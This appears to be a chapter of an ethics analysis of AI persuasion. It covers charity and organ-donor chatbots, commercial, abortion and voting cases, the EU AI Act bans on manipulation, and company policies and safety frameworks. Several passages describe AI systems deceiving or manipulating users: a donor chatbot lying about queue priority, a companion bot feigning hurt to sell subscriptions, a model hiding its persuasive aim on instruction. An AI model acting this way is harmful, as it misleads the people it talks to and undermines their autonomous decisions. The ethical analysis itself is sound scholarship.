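In *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, Joshi raises a subtler problem with interfering in people's inquiries to make their beliefs more accurate. What someone should believe depends on all her evidence, and the pieces interact, so changing one belief can unexpectedly affect others. Suppose a chatbot persuades a man that hospitals never let registered donors die for their organs, partly by teaching him to distrust shocking stories about hospitals. A year later, that distrust leads him to dismiss a true report about dangerous surgery at his local hospital. The chatbot could probably avoid this by giving him specific evidence about donors without trying to change his general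 outlook, which is close to what worked in the experiments.

### Giving to charity and joining the donor register

Charity was one of the field's first test cases. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, wanted to build a system that could raise money in conversation, so they first studied how people do it. They collected 1,017 dialogues in which one paid online worker tried to persuade another to give part of the payment for the task to Save the Children. Of those asked, 54 per cent gave something, as did 42 per cent of the persuaders, who could also donate.

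The researchers labelled ten strategies in 300 of the dialogues, including logical appeals, emotional appeals, personal stories and asking for a small sum before a larger one. Only practical information about how to donate had a significant positive association with giving. The researchers point out that even this association may be misleading, because people who already mean to give are more likely to ask how. They also found hints that different strategies suit different personalities. For example, emotional appeals were associated with more donations among extroverts, but the sample was too small to support firm conclusions.

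In the ethical part of their paper, Wang and colleagues write that an intention to benefit the *listener* must come before any engineering, but they justify their own task by saying that it benefits children. The children were not in the conversation, and the listeners ended it with less money. Both standards are respectable, but a fundraiser can benefit children without benefiting listeners. Wang and colleagues move from one standard to the other within a few lines and overlook that they need a reason for asking people to give.

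People may ask each other for help, and the person asked may say no. An honest request that can be refused without penalty treats the listener as someone who can weigh a stranger's need against her own plans. Asking becomes a problem when it is so effective that few people refuse. One sign of this would be many people agreeing in the chat and then backing out, which Wang and colleagues recorded. After the conversation, each participant privately typed in the amount to give. In the labelled dialogues, 88 of the people who had agreed to donate then gave nothing. (The paper puts this at 43 per cent of them, but 88 of the 236 people it mentions would be 37 per cent.) Some may never have intended to donate. Others may have agreed to please a partner and changed their minds once nobody was watching, in which case the private box let them act on their own judgement.

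Asking someone to join the donor register is like asking her to give to charity, except that it involves her money less and her feelings about her body more. The health service could keep the decision private by letting the chatbot argue for registration but not take it. Visitors would close the chat and fill in the form on another page, or use a link that arrives the next morning. The service would then have better grounds for saying that those who registered meant to. Some people would forget, so it should send a reminder.

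### A purchase, an abortion and a vote

A shop's chatbot that persuades people to buy things serves its deployer, which is not wrong in itself. Shop assistants do the same, and both sides usually gain. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's example of a bad case is financial software whose makers have agreed with certain companies to promote their shares. The profit matters because it can steer the advice away from what the customer wants. If two novels would suit a reader equally well, she loses nothing when the chatbot recommends the one that earns the shop more. If she asked for a short thriller and it persuades her to buy a long sponsored one, it has replaced her goal with the shop's. A deployer could test for this by checking whether the recommendation changes when the commission does.

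Mitchell and Douglas use abortion to illustrate standing. Bertha has just learned that she is pregnant and doesn't know whether to continue. Alice, an acquaintance, has a firm opinion and excellent arguments that nobody has asked for. Mitchell and Douglas deliberately don't say which side Alice is on, because they would object to her trying to persuade Bertha whichever side she took. Alice would push Bertha to deliberate before she is ready, imply that Bertha can't work it out alone, and perhaps lead her into a choice that she would have recognized as wrong for her if she had thought it through herself.

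A deployer that used searches to find pregnant women and sent them a persuasive chatbot would be in Alice's position thousands of times over. It could not defend itself by citing the benefit to others, since the dispute is largely about whether a fetus is one of the others whose interests count. If Bertha herself asks a chatbot for the best case on each side, she has invited it to set out the arguments, and refusing would leave her with less help. But she has not invited it to press one of them or return to it the next day.

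Persuading people how to vote seems different, because democracies depend on it. Canvassers knock on doors uninvited, and few people think this wrongs anyone. A vote also affects everybody who has to live under the result, so it isn't private in the way a pregnancy is. The case against machines must therefore rest on what they add to human persuasion. In the contests with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 per cent of listeners who had initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders. These were opinions on policies, which usually change more easily than votes. But if anything like this held in an election, the campaign with the best model might win even if another had a better case or better advocates.

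Rival campaigns that all use AI will cancel each other out, as they are supposed to do with advertising, only if they have equally good models and reach the same people. Small parties have rarely been able to match large ones in either respect.

Machines also make it easier to tell each voter only what that voter wants to hear. A canvassing chatbot would do this by default, while a politician needs careful scheduling and staff. Mitchell and Douglas discuss an example by Claudia Mills, in which a politician tells unemployed workers about jobs, gay voters about gay rights and fiscal conservatives about budget cuts, and keeps each group from hearing what it would dislike. Mills thought this acceptable because nobody can talk about everything. Mitchell and Douglas answer that he is avoiding the topics that would lose him votes, rather than choosing the ones his listeners care about most, and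 that they may wrongly infer from his silence that he has nothing important to say on the topics he avoids. Mitchell makes a similar argument elsewhere about targeted advertising and campaigns that use only rational persuasion.

### Where the standards disagree

The table applies each standard to the cases.

| The machine argues for... | Own goals | Interests | Endorsement on reflection | Benefit to others | Established fact |
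|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking, at the user's request | Yes | Yes | Very likely | Some | Yes |
| Giving up a conspiracy theory | If she wants true beliefs | Usually | Likely | Often | Yes |
| A charitable donation | If she wants to give | Rarely | Varies | Yes | Only on what the charity does |
| Registering as an organ donor | If she already leans that way | Neutral | Varies | Yes | Only on how donation works |
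| A purchase that profits the deployer | If it is what she came for | Varies | Varies | Mainly the deployer | Only on the product |
| Having, or not having, an abortion | Only if she has decided | Disputed | Unknown | Disputed | Only on the medicine |
| Voting for a party | If she already supports it | Disputed | Unknown | Disputed | Only on the record |

The standards all permit the stop-smoking chatbot but disagree about most other cases. A deployer that had to satisfy every standard could run little else, while one that had to satisfy only one could justify nearly anything, because a zealot can always claim that the persuasion benefits others.

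Requiring established fact for every conclusion would rule out the donor chatbot, since no fact establishes that people ought to register. It would also rule out most persuasion, including arguments for abolishing slavery. The requirement suits a persuader's factual claims better, whatever the conclusion. A workable position on conclusions is that the less an end matches what the listener already wants, the more the deployer owes her in other ways. A man who has asked for help to quit can fairly expect some nagging. A visitor whose organs would help a stranger can expect one honest request, and Bertha can expect that nobody else will start the conversation.

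What a machine may persuade people to do also depends on who deploys it. A political party may campaign for itself, but a government department that used a chatbot to persuade citizens to re-elect the government would be misusing public money and public trust to influence the voters who are supposed to judge that government. The health service could encourage people to join the organ donor register and still have to stay out of a referendum on making donation automatic.

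### A lie about a fine

Stock and colleagues leave open whether a good end can excuse a lie. In their example, a system can lie to a householder about a fine so that he takes polluting waste to a distant depot, or honestly persuade him to label the waste and leave it in the basement, which is worse for the environment.

Even judged only by results, a lie can do worse than an honest argument. Suppose the system talks to 100 households. A trip to the depot prevents 10 units of pollution, and the less demanding basement option prevents 6. The lie persuades 60 households to go to the depot, preventing 600 units, while the honest argument persuades 80 to use the basement option, preventing 480. But some households will discover that there is no fine. If more than 12 of the 60 do, and go back to throwing the waste in with their ordinary rubbish, the lie prevents less pollution than the argument.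 This count leaves out whether those households will believe the system when it later warns them of something real.

The numbers are invented, and in another town the lie might do more good than harm. Even then, the householder would have reason to complain that he gave up his Saturday to avoid a penalty that does not exist, and that he had no say in whether clean groundwater was worth the drive. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's ban on misinformation also forbids the lie, without weighing its effects. They defend their rules largely by the good that comes from always following them, and a machine that talks to a whole city is better placed than any single liar to destroy that good.

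The dilemma also depends on the system having only two things to say. It could instead tell the householder that the depot is the better choice, admit that the trip is a nuisance, and offer the basement as second best. If hardly anyone then drives to the depot, the council learns that it needs a collection van, which a successful lie would have hidden.

### What the law forbids

Article 5(1)(a) and (b) of the European Union's AI Act ban two kinds of harmful influence. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks either can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A practice falls under a ban only if it meets every element of that ban.

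| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Selling, supplying or using an AI system | The same |
| Means | Subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Aim or effect | Materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorting behaviour |
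| Decision | One the person would not otherwise have made | No separate requirement |
| Harm | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm to that person or another, actual or reasonably likely |

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on these bans, published in February 2025, show how it interprets the law. They exclude lawful persuasion from the bans, meaning persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. Under the guidelines, a system can be manipulative even if nobody intended it to be, for instance because it learned manipulative techniques in training. A health service that rewarded its chatbot for registrations could not defend itself simply by saying that it never told the chatbot to make people feel guilty.

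The donor chatbot would probably not need a defence under this article, however, even in its worst version, which tells visitors that registered donors go to the front of the queue for organs. This lie leads some visitors to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, but a court would also have to find that joining the register does significant harm to someone, which is doubtful. The ban requires both a bad method and a harmful result, so it does not cover a system that lies for a harmless end or one that leads people to ruin using only plain arguments. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection and medical consent, have to cover these cases.

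Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act covers only the vulnerabilities it lists, which include childhood, dementia and extreme poverty. Grief isn't listed, so a chatbot that exploited bereaved relatives would more likely fall under Article 5(1)(a), if it did enough harm.

Since July 2026, China has regulated AI services that imitate people. The December 2025 draft of the rules covered services that simulate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It forbade providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Unlike the European rule, it did not require significant harm, but it covered fewer products. It would clearly apply to a companion chatbot that acted hurt until its user bought a subscription, but a donor chatbot that didn't pretend to be a friend might not count as such a service.

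### What the companies forbid

AI companies restrict persuasion in their customer terms. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services for political campaigning, lobbying, election interference or discouraging people from voting. Anthropic relaxed a similarly broad ban in September 2025. Its policy now generally allows political content but prohibits uses that deceive voters, disrupt democratic processes or target voters for a campaign.

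Both companies would allow the donor chatbot. If the health service wanted the same chatbot to argue for a law making everyone a donor by default, OpenAI's terms would prohibit this, while under Anthropic's it would depend on whether the chatbot was honest and whom it targeted. OpenAI's rule is easier to apply but treats honest and dishonest campaigners alike. Anthropic's rule better reflects the moral difference between them but is harder to enforce, because the company has to find out whether a customer is deceiving people.

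These terms bind customers but have little effect on how the models behave. The OpenAI model in the UK experiment on disclosure almost always complied when told to argue for a policy and hide its aim. A campaign that ignored the terms would risk losing its account, but the chatbot would be unlikely to refuse. A campaign that ran an open model on its own computers would avoid the account risk too.

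Developers also have safety frameworks, which commit them to extra precautions when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Because the threshold concerns large-scale harm, a model well below it could still persuade many pensioners to hand over their savings.

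OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Its highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list and said it would address the risk through its usage policies, its rules for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse. One advantage of this approach is that usage policies can take account of who is persuading whom of what, which heavily affects the harm, while a test of a model's ability cannot. But usage policies work only where the company can see how its models are used, and the change also ended the framework's requirement to measure how persuasive each new model was before release.

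European rules have partly restored that duty. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess their most capable models for four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. Meta refused, but the AI Act still requires it to assess and reduce serious risks from its most capable models without the code.
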